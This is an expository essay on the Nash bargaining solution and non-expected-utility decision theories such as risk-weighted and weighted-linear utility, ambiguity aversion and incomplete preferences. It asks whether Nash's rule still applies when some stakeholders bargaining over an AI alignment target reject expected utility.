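# Applying the Nash bargaining solution when some bargainers are not expected utility maximisers

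## Bargaining problems, expected utility and the Nash solution

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule from game theory for picking one agreement out of the many that a group of people could all accept. John Nash published it in 1950, and it is still the standard rule of its kind. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, proposes that an AI's alignment target (what its designers build it to act in accordance with) should come from a bargain among stakeholders (the people and groups whose views ought to count). But Nash's rule assumes that the bargainers rank gambles by expected utility, and some stakeholders reject expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rational agents need not comply with the theory. Can Nash's rule still be used when some of the bargainers reject it?

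### What makes up a bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. Examples include an employer and a trade union, or two states that trade with each other. Nash idealises the problem by assuming that both are highly rational, that each can accurately compare his own desires for different things, that each knows the other's tastes, and that both are equally good at negotiating.

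A description of a two-person bargaining problem specifies the feasible agreements, what happens if the bargainers reach none, and their preferences. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, write this as $\langle X, D, \succeq_1, \succeq_2 \rangle$. $X$ is the set of feasible agreements in physical terms (such as who gets which goods), $D$ is the disagreement event, and $\succeq_1$ and $\succeq_2$ are the bargainers' preferences over lotteries whose prizes come from $X$ and $D$. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability. In this literature, a solution is a rule that assigns an outcome to every bargaining problem.

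In Nash's example, Bill and Jack each own a few objects and have no money. The feasible agreements are all the swaps they could make. The disagreement point is that each keeps what he has.

Bargaining theory uses lotteries for two reasons, although a swap, such as a pen for a bat, involves no chance. First, lotteries are often agreements themselves. If two people want the same indivisible object, tossing a coin for it may be the only fair deal available, and Nash explicitly allows a "fair bargain" that uses chance to decide who gains. Second, and more important for what follows, lotteries provide a way to measure how strongly a person wants something.

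### From preferences over lotteries to a utility function

That Bill prefers the pen to the box is a fact about order. A bargain needs more than order, since a sensible compromise should depend on whether Bill slightly prefers the pen or would give up nearly everything for it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the theory of utility that Nash borrowed, read the strength of a preference off the risks a person will take to satisfy it. Their theorem starts from four conditions on a person's ranking of lotteries:

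- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that no probability could balance it.
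- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking.

Independence is the least familiar of these and the one that most alternatives to expected utility drop or weaken. Take someone who would rather spend a week in Rome than a week in Oslo. Offer her a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of Rome and a 90 per cent chance of staying at home, or one with a 10 per cent chance of Oslo and the same 90 per cent chance of staying at home. By independence she prefers the Rome ticket. The two tickets differ only in the case where she travels, and in that case she prefers Rome. (Nash's version of the condition covers only ties: if A and B are equally desirable, they remain so after each is mixed with C.)

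A person who meets all four conditions behaves as if she attached a number to each outcome and chose the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. That makes her an expected utility maximiser, and the numbers are her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

The proof shows how to find these utilities. The best outcome, Rome, gets utility 1 and the worst, staying at home, gets 0. By continuity, she finds some gamble between Rome and home as good as Oslo for certain. If that gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of Rome, Oslo has utility 0.7. By independence, we can replace Oslo with this gamble in a coin toss between Oslo and home. The toss then becomes a 35 per cent chance of Rome, and 0.35 is also the average of 0.7 and 0. The same substitution reduces any lottery over the three outcomes to a chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, and she prefers the lottery with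 the larger chance.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If $u$ represents her preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Her choices determine the ratios of utility differences, so the utility of Oslo is seven tenths of the way from that of home to that of Rome on every such scale. But they don't determine how her utilities compare with anyone else's. A rule that added her utility to Bill's would need a conversion rate between their scales, which the theorem doesn't provide.

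### Nash's axioms and the formula

Given a utility function for each of the two bargainers, every agreement corresponds to a point in the plane whose coordinates are their utilities. Call the set of these points $S$ and the point for disagreement $d$. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, state Nash's definition of a bargaining problem as the pair $\langle S, d \rangle$, where $S$ is compact and convex, contains $d$, and contains at least one point better than $d$ for both people. Compactness means that $S$ is bounded and includes its edge, so a continuous function on it reaches a maximum. Convexity means that the straight line between any two points of $S$ stays inside $S$. Nash gets convexity from lotteries. If the bargainers can agree on either of two deals, they can also agree to choose between them by a weighted coin, and because expected utility is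 an average, the point for this mixed deal lies on the line between the other two.

Nash then lays down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet. In the usual modern statement there are four.

Efficiency rules out any agreement if another feasible one is better for both people. Nash's reason is that each person wants to do as well as he can from the final bargain.

Symmetry requires that the two people get the same utility when nothing in $\langle S, d \rangle$ distinguishes them. Nash takes this to express equal bargaining skill.

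Invariance to rescaling means that replacing someone's utility function with another that represents the same preferences changes the numbers but not the agreement. Nash does not list this axiom separately because his account of utility already treats the scale as arbitrary. Volij and Winter explain that the outcome should depend on people's preferences, not on how a theorist represents them. They also point out that the axiom applies to cases this rationale does not cover. In their example, two people bargain over 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to its holder. The second person's chips then become worth two cents each. If both people value money in proportion to its amount, the new problem is a rescaled copy of the old one, so invariance requires the same division of chips. A 25–25 split now pays one person 25 cents and the other 50. Because the second person really does receive more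 money, it is debatable whether the division of chips should stay the same.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if some agreements are removed from a bargaining problem and the original solution is still available, it remains the solution. (Despite its name, the axiom is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries.) Nash argues that two people who regard a certain bargain as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue various other bargains, and that such a promise leaves them in exactly the problem with those bargains removed. Not everyone accepts the axiom's consequences. For example, two people who would split a pie evenly must still split it evenly after learning that one of them can eat no more than half, although that person now gets everything he could have hoped for and the other does not. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining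 Problem*, prove that a different set of four axioms singles out a different solution.

Nash's result is that exactly one rule satisfies all four of his conditions. Among the points of $S$ that improve on disagreement for both people, it selects the one that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

This quantity is the Nash product, the product of the bargainers' utility gains over the disagreement point. Bill and Jack show it at work. Nash gives these utilities for their goods and assumes that the utility of a collection is the sum of the utilities of its parts:

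| Item | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the solution, Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. He gives up 8 and gets 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and gets 9, a gain of 5. The Nash product is 12 × 5 = 60.

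Bill gives Jack the ball, although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 for him and 4 for Jack, instead of 12 and 5. The sum would be higher (18 against 17), but the product would be lower (56 against 60). Giving up the ball raises Jack's gain by a quarter and lowers Bill's by a seventh, and only these proportions determine whether the product rises. This is also why rescaling does not change the ranking of deals by product. If all of Jack's utilities are multiplied by ten, as the theorem permits, every Nash product grows tenfold. The ranking by sum reverses, because the deal that includes the ball now has the larger total, 62 against 54.

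One could add people's utilities after putting them on a common scale, for instance by giving each utility function the same variance. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers this for agents with different values who seek a compromise, and argues against it because it can leave some of them worse off than no compromise would. The Nash solution cannot do this, since it is chosen only from agreements that improve on disagreement for everyone.

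This protection makes the disagreement point important. Suppose two people who value money in proportion to its amount divide 100 dollars, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 50. If one of them would instead get 20 dollars without an agreement, the product becomes $(x - 20)(100 - x)$, where $x$ is her share, and is largest at $x = 60$. Her better fallback gets her 10 dollars more, even though she never uses it.

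For more than two people the formula simply gains factors. With $n$ bargainers the solution maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i),$$

and Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Nash's axioms carry over to $n$ players. There is also a weighted version for bargainers who should not count equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, ask how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is correct. They treat the theories as the bargainers, and they raise each theory's gain to the power $p_i$, her degree of confidence in it. Splitting one theory into two identical copies, and its weight between them, then makes no difference, because the exponents add up to what they were before. In the unweighted formula an extra copy would be an extra factor, and its view would count twice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt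 assume that every theory in the bargain handles uncertainty by expected utility. They admit in a footnote that this is awkward, since some moral theories do not, and that they do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to do without the assumption.

### Why the axioms leave only the product

The first step in Nash's proof is to check that the product has a single highest point on $S$. Compactness guarantees at least one. If there were two, their midpoint would also be in $S$, by convexity, and would have a larger product, which is a contradiction.

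Next, rescale. Write $(u_1^N, u_2^N)$ for the point with the largest Nash product. The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) give the transformation for an arbitrary disagreement point:

$$x_i = \frac{u_i - d_i}{u_i^N - d_i}.$$

Subtracting $d_i$ from person $i$'s utility moves the disagreement point to $(0,0)$, and then dividing by $u_i^N - d_i$ moves the point with the largest product to $(1,1)$. These steps change only the zero and unit of each person's utility, so by invariance they do not change the agreement.

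In the new coordinates, no point of the set lies above the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$. Suppose one did, and call it $(a, b)$ with $a + b > 2$. By convexity the set would also contain every point on the way from $(1,1)$ to $(a,b)$. A small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way along, the product is

$$1 + \varepsilon(a + b - 2) + \varepsilon^2 (a-1)(b-1).$$

For small enough $\varepsilon$, the positive middle term outweighs the last term, so the product exceeds 1, which contradicts 1 being the maximum.

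The whole set is bounded and lies on or below that line, so it fits inside a large enough square that has one side along the line and is symmetric about the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. If the square were the set of feasible agreements, symmetry would require its solution to lie on the diagonal, where both people get the same utility, and efficiency would require it to be the farthest point of the square along that diagonal, which is $(1,1)$. This point also belongs to the actual set, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is the solution there too. Undoing the rescaling turns it back into the agreement with the largest Nash product.

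### A pie and a risk-averse bargainer

Let Ann and Ben divide a pie of size 1, with nothing for either if they disagree. Ann's slice is $x$ and her utility is $x$. Ben's slice is $1 - x$ and his utility is its square root. The Nash product is

$$x\sqrt{1-x}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $2(1 - x) = x$, so $x = 2/3$. Ann gets two thirds of the pie and Ben gets one third. The product is about 0.385 at this split, compared with about 0.354 at an even split.

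The reasoning about proportions from Bill's ball applies again. At an even split, moving one hundredth of the pie from Ben to Ann raises her utility by 2 per cent and lowers his by only about 1 per cent, because a small percentage change in a quantity changes its square root by about half that percentage. The product of their utilities therefore rises until Ann has two thirds of the pie, where the two percentages are equal. Miklánek, in *Game Theory*, generalises the problem by setting one bargainer's utility equal to his slice raised to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The same calculation gives that bargainer $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the pie. This is Ben's third at $\gamma = 1/2$ and a fifth at $\gamma = 1/4$, and it approaches half as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

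Economists call Ben risk-averse, which under expected utility theory means that his utility function is concave, so it flattens out as his slice grows. A coin toss for the whole pie has an expected utility of 0.5 for him, the same as a quarter of the pie for certain, so he would trade the coin toss for any larger slice. Ann would trade it only for more than half. The example illustrates the well-known result that a bargainer who becomes more risk-averse gets less and the other gets more, although this can fail when the feasible agreements themselves involve risk.

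Volij and Winter find this puzzling. Ann and Ben agree on a division that involves no gamble, so it is unclear why Ben's attitude to gambles should reduce his share of the pie. Volij and Winter report the economist Alvin Roth's answer that the risk lies in the negotiation itself, since neither side knows what the other will do and the talks might collapse. They are not convinced, because the probability of a collapse appears nowhere in Nash's model. Their doubt seems right as far as the formal model goes. The formula depends on the curvature of Ben's utility function, and expected utility theory uses that curvature to represent both how much he values each further bite of pie and how he feels about taking chances.

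Other theories of choice separate a person's attitude to risk from the utility of outcomes. In the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which Volij and Winter apply to bargaining, utility is proportional to money and risk aversion is represented by a convex function applied to the probabilities. One therefore cannot infer how risk-averse such a bargainer is from his preferences among sure amounts of money. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility also attributes part of a person's caution to how she weights probabilities.

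## Decision theories that depart from expected utility

Each theory below gives up independence, completeness or continuity, so people who follow it need not have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Independence has attracted the most opposition, largely because of one example.

### Independence and the Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make and that no expected utility maximiser can make together. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the first choice is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble that probably pays a million, might pay five million and has a small chance of paying nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. We can lay out all four options as draws from 100 numbered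 tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of one million | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| 10% chance of five million | nothing | $5m | nothing |

The typical pattern is to take the sure million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of five million in the second. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. An expected utility maximiser who prefers the sure million to the gamble must have

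$$u_1 > 0.01u_0 + 0.89u_1 + 0.10u_5, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11u_1 > 0.01u_0 + 0.10u_5.$$

If she also prefers the 10 per cent chance of five million, then

$$0.90u_0 + 0.10u_5 > 0.89u_0 + 0.11u_1, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.01u_0 + 0.10u_5 > 0.11u_1.$$

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Within each choice in the table, tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect which option is preferred. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical.

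The pattern is still easy to defend. Someone who takes the gamble over the sure million accepts a risk of getting nothing that she could have avoided. In the second choice, she will probably get nothing whichever gamble she picks. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, objects that expected utility theory does not allow for people caring about "global" properties of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is.

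Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a weighting function $r$ to the usual utilities and probabilities. For a lottery that gives the better of two outcomes with probability $p$, the value is

$$u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})].$$

The person is certain to get at least the worse outcome, so it counts in full. The possible improvement counts in proportion to $r(p)$, which never falls as $p$ rises and runs from $r(0) = 0$ to $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the formula is ordinary expected utility. For more outcomes, ordered from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, each step up gets the weight of the probability of climbing at least that far:

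$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})].$$

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) applies this to a man choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of utility 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximiser joins it. With $r(p) = p^2$ the start-up is worth only 3.10, and he keeps the stable job. With $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$ the start-up is worth 4.88, and he joins it. Buchak calls people with a convex $r$, such as $p^2$, risk-avoidant, because improvements count for proportionally less as they become less likely. People with a concave $r$, such as $\sqrt{p}$, are risk-inclined.

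The Allais choices now fit. Take $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million:

- The sure million is worth 1.
- The gamble is worth $r(0.99) \times 1 + r(0.10) \times 1 = 0.9801 + 0.0100 = 0.9901$.
- The 10 per cent chance of five million is worth $r(0.10) \times 2 = 0.0200$.
- The 11 per cent chance of one million is worth $r(0.11) \times 1 = 0.0121$.

In both choices, going for the five million lowers the chance of winning at least a million by one percentage point. The loss of value is 0.0199 when that chance falls from 100 to 99 per cent, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11 to 10 per cent. The 10 per cent chance of the larger prize adds 0.0100 in either choice, which outweighs the second loss but not the first.

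Buchak's main argument is that a person's utilities and probabilities do not determine how she should pursue what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia article illustrates this with two coffee drinkers, each of whom prefers one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to give both the same kind of concave utility function, although they value the second cup differently. On Buchak's view, the second drinker has a linear utility function and a convex $r$, and she makes no mistake in reasoning.

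Buchak also proves a theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If preferences meet axioms strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory, they determine a unique $r$, a unique probability function, and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. She replaces full independence with a condition that covers only gambles in which the possible events have the same order from worst to best. The condition does not cover the Allais options, because ticket 1 pays less than ticket 12 in the gamble but more than ticket 12 in the 11 per cent chance of one million.

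Some defenders of expected utility redescribe the outcomes instead. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million comes with regret, so it may be worse than getting nothing in the second choice. If these are two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Critics of this strategy point out that the axioms may then rule out nothing, since a theorist can split an outcome in two whenever someone seems to violate them.

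### Yaari's theory and weighted-linear utility

In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) replaces independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. He mixes two lotteries by lining up the payments of each from best to worst and averaging them rank by rank. If a person prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after each is mixed with the same third lottery in this way. For money prizes, the resulting formula is Buchak's with utility equal to the amount of money.

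Ben, from the pie example, maximises expected utility with a square-root utility function, so he values a coin toss for the whole pie at a quarter of the pie. A bargainer who follows Yaari's theory with $r(p) = p^2$ also values it at a quarter. But if the toss is between half the pie and all of it, Ben values it at about 0.73 of the pie and the other bargainer at 0.625. Ben is cautious because extra pie matters less to him the more he has. The other bargainer values each extra bit of pie equally, and is cautious only because $r$ gives the chance of the larger share less weight than its probability.

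Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences. But they object that her theory violates an axiom called betweenness: if you find two options equally good, you should be indifferent to randomising between them. Suppose $r(p) = p^2$, and compare a sure outcome of utility 0.25 with a coin toss between utilities 0 and 1. Both are worth 0.25. Now let another coin decide which of them you get. The result is a 25 per cent chance of 0, a 50 per cent chance of 0.25 and a 25 per cent chance of 1, which is worth

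$$0.75^2 \times 0.25 + 0.25^2 \times 0.75 = 0.1875.$$

So this person would pay to avoid a random choice between two things that she regards as equally good.

Williamson and Bottomley defend weighted-linear utility, in which the weight $w(x)$ depends on the outcome itself rather than on its rank in the lottery:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, w(x_i)\, u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\, w(x_i)}.$$

A cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight. With the same utilities as before, weights of 12, 1.5 and 1 for nothing, one million and five million produce both Allais choices. The sure million has a value of 1, compared with 0.987 for the gamble, and the 10 per cent chance of five million has a value of 0.0183, compared with 0.0152 for the 11 per cent chance of one million. The formula also satisfies betweenness, because the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of the lotteries in it. Williamson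 and Bottomley see another advantage: the formula allows people to be more cautious with millions of dollars than with loose change. They object that expected utility and Buchak's theory both make risk matter in the same way at every scale.

Betweenness may be a good norm, but *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports widespread violations in experiments. These violations were less systematic when experimenters presented the mixture in two stages rather than as a single list of probabilities.

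In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) survey formal models of risk, including Buchak's theory, weighted-linear utility and prospect theory, and ask how an AI agent should handle risk on a user's behalf. They favour keeping risk attitudes separate from utilities. In their example, Kate loves the food at a new restaurant but avoids it because she might not get a table, while Tate dislikes the food and does not mind the risk. Going to the restaurant could have the same utility for both, and that single number would hide what each of them cares about. Clatterbuck and colleagues nevertheless advise developers who fit an AI to users' risk attitudes not to treat any of these models as the truth about users.

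### Unknown probabilities

In every example so far the probabilities are given. Often they aren't, and some people then rank bets in ways that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Daniel Ellsberg's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. When the prize for drawing a winning colour is $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected utility, the first preference implies that they think red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse.

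Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that permits both preferences, maxmin expected utility. The person has a set $C$ of probability functions instead of a single one. She works out a bet's expected utility under each of them and values the bet at the lowest result:

$$\min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is what bet $f$ pays in state $s$. Give $100 utility 1 and nothing utility 0, and let $C$ contain every possible mix of black and yellow. Red is then worth 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

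Independence fails here because mixing bets can protect against ignorance. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to this person. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide which to take, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever is in the urn, so the mixture is worth 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only for mixing with a constant act, which yields the same thing in every state and so offers no such protection.

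The best argument for theories of this kind is that evidence does not always support a precise probability. Suppose you can bet on either of two tennis matches. You know that the players in the first are evenly matched, but you know nothing about the players in the second. It is natural to call the chances even in both matches, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first. Judging each option by its lowest expected utility may be too pessimistic, and other rules average the lowest with the highest, or with the expected utility given by the person's best estimate of the probabilities.

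Someone who follows the maxmin rule still maximises expected utility when the probabilities are known, because $C$ then contains only one function for those outcomes. She therefore has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over lotteries with stated probabilities. Her preferences depart from expected utility only for agreements whose consequences have unknown probabilities.

### Incomplete preferences

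Many people who have no preference between a career in the military and one in the priesthood would still have none if the military salary were slightly higher, even though they clearly prefer the better-paid military career to the original one. They therefore seem not to be indifferent between the original two careers, because if they found them equally good, the higher salary would make them prefer the military. Their preferences would then violate completeness, which requires anyone who prefers neither of two options to find them equally good.

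We can represent her by a set of utility functions, each of which compares the two careers in a different way. She prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility on every function in the set. This leaves open what she may choose when the functions rank the options differently. Suppose one function ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Maximality, a permissive rule, rules out an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility on every function, so she may choose B. E-admissibility is stricter and allows only options that come first on at least one function, so she may not choose B.

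Imprecise probabilities can produce the same gaps. If one bet counts as better than another only when it has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set from Ellsberg's urn, then a bet on red is neither better nor worse than a bet on black, nor equally good. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule keeps preferences complete by assigning each bet a single number, its minimum expected utility over the set, but it gives up independence.

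Some philosophers deny that there are gaps. They hold that there is always a fact about which career is better, though we may be unable to discover it. They can treat the choice as one made under uncertainty about value, assign probabilities to the possible answers and maximise expected utility as usual.

### Absolute priority for one value

Some views give one good absolute priority over another, so that no amount of the lesser good makes up for any loss of the greater. A lexicographic utility function represents this by assigning each outcome a pair of numbers. Someone with such a view compares lotteries by the expected value of the first number and uses the expected value of the second only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate continuity.

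A bargainer who gives absolute priority to avoiding deaths violates continuity. She prefers ten dollars and no deaths to no money and no deaths, and prefers both to one death. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good for her as the middle one. But any gamble with a chance of death is worse, and a gamble with no chance of death gives her the ten dollars for certain, which is better.

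The classic argument for a priority this strong is Pascal's wager. If eternal life has infinite value, then any chance of it outweighs all finite goods. The main drawback of giving small probabilities this much weight is that the lesser value would hardly ever affect a decision, because in practice almost any two actions differ slightly in the probability of something as serious as a death.

Continuity also fails if a person gives absolute priority to the worst case. The maximin rule, which is the limit of extreme risk avoidance in Buchak's theory, ranks gambles only by their worst outcomes, so improving any other outcome does not affect the ranking. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, avoids this by letting the weights go to infinity. The worst outcome still takes priority, but if two gambles have the same worst outcome with the same probability, their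 ranking can depend on the better outcomes.

### Principle, error and causal decision theory

Many people who violate expected utility don't endorse any of these theories. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed prospect theory to predict behaviour, including behaviour that people might wish to correct. Under prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point instead of their final position, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but when the same outcomes were described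 as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

Few people would defend making their choice depend on the wording. But someone may keep her Allais preferences after seeing that they conflict with independence, and be able to say why the chance of getting nothing matters to her. It would be a mistake to correct her preferences as if they were slips. Choices alone often do not show whether a person's preferences are slips or ones she would defend. Mongin (2019) takes up Allais's phrase "the experimental definition of rationality" and suggests that experiments could help determine which hypotheses about choice are defensible as norms.

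Causal and evidential decision theorists both compute expected utilities, by multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding up the results, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists weight an outcome by its probability given that the person performs the act, and causal decision theorists weight it by how likely the act is to bring it about. These probabilities can differ when an act is evidence of something that it does not cause. Two bargainers can disagree about which to use and still each have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

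### How common these attitudes are

Much of the evidence on attitudes to risk does not test expected utility. In a 2002 experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten choices between a safer option, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 to 100 per cent over the ten choices. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safer option four times and then switches to the riskier one. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81 per cent of participants switched later than that, 13 to 29 per cent switched at that point, and 6 to 15 per cent switched earlier. Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income, and found that nearly all of them were somewhat risk-averse, and more so at higher stakes.

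Such results show that people are risk-averse about money, which a concave utility function can explain. Ben, an expected utility maximiser with square-root utility, would pick Holt and Laury's safer option six times. Clatterbuck and colleagues take the results as evidence that most people depart from expected utility, but that does not follow.

Refusals of small, favourable bets are harder to explain that way. In *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, Collins describes a 2006 study by Nicholas Barberis and colleagues that offered people a coin toss to win $550 or lose $500. Among clients of a private bank with a median wealth above $10 million, 71 per cent refused. Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth must also turn down one that risks $1,000, however large the prize. On Buchak's theory,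 a person with $r(p) = p^2$ and utility proportional to money would refuse the bank clients' bet but would risk $1,000 for anything above $3,000. Prospect theory can also explain the refusals, because it gives extra weight to losses, so they do not show that the clients choose as Buchak's theory describes.

The Allais choices test independence directly, and the results vary with the design. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and call the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters show each lottery as a single list of probabilities. In some other designs the opposite pattern is more likely. The motive is also in doubt, as Stecher and co-authors (2020) found in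 laboratory experiments that an aversion to receiving nothing explained the violations, with little or no sign of a special preference for certainty.

Researchers also disagree about a related violation, the common ratio effect. For example, someone might prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so switching violates independence. In 2024 McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued that comparing such pairs of choices gives biased results when people choose partly at random. They asked people to value lotteries instead, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that the valuation method is also biased. They devised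 a stricter test based on pairs of choices, applied it to existing data and found the effect "highly prevalent". Because the method is still in dispute, there is no reliable figure for the share of people who violate independence.

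## Where Nash's argument needs expected utility

Suppose A and B both want an indivisible prize. They can agree on any lottery that gives it to A with probability $p$ and to B otherwise. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything. If both maximise expected utility, we can set each one's utility at 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting the prize. The Nash product is then $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin.

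Now let B follow Buchak's theory with the weighting function $r(q) = q^2$. He values a chance $q$ of the prize at $q^2$. If we put that number into Nash's formula, the product becomes

$$p(1-p)^2.$$

Its derivative is $(1-p)(1-3p)$, so it peaks at $p = 1/3$, and B gets the prize with probability 2/3.

Nash's argument may not support this result. It relies on expected utility to fix the utility scale, to ensure that a lottery over two agreements gives each person the average of the agreements' utilities, and to justify describing a bargaining problem by utility pairs alone.

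### The utility scale

B's larger chance comes from the numbers we used to represent his preferences over these lotteries, not from the preferences themselves. His only possible outcomes are the prize and nothing, so he can only prefer larger chances to smaller ones, as an expected utility maximiser does. De Clippel (2009) points out in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* that only one preference relation is possible over lotteries of this kind. Since $q^2$ and $q$ put B's lotteries in the same order, we can take the square root of every number we gave him and still describe the same preferences, but the formula then returns to $p = 1/2$.

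Other theories offer still other numbers for the same ranking:

| B's value for a chance $q$ | Where the number comes from | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | expected utility | 50% | 50% |
| $q^2$ | Buchak's theory, risk-avoidant B | 33% | 67% |
| $\sqrt{q}$ | Buchak's theory, risk-inclined B | 67% | 33% |
| $q/(2-q)$ | weighted-linear utility, with twice the weight on nothing as on the prize | 41% | 59% |

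If B's value is $q^k$, the product peaks at $p = 1/(1+k)$. By choosing $k$, we can put the peak at any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Nash's invariance axiom covers only changes of zero and unit, so it does not remove this freedom. Squaring B's numbers changes the exponent on his factor in the Nash product from 1 to 2, which has the effect of counting him twice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use exponents deliberately to give some bargainers more weight than others. Here the exponent comes from B's attitude to risk, and nobody has argued that he deserves double weight. In *Bargaining via Weber's law*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) derive weights from how large a change in utility each bargainer will tolerate. They call the weighted solution meaningless without some such method, because arbitrary weights can produce any efficient agreement.

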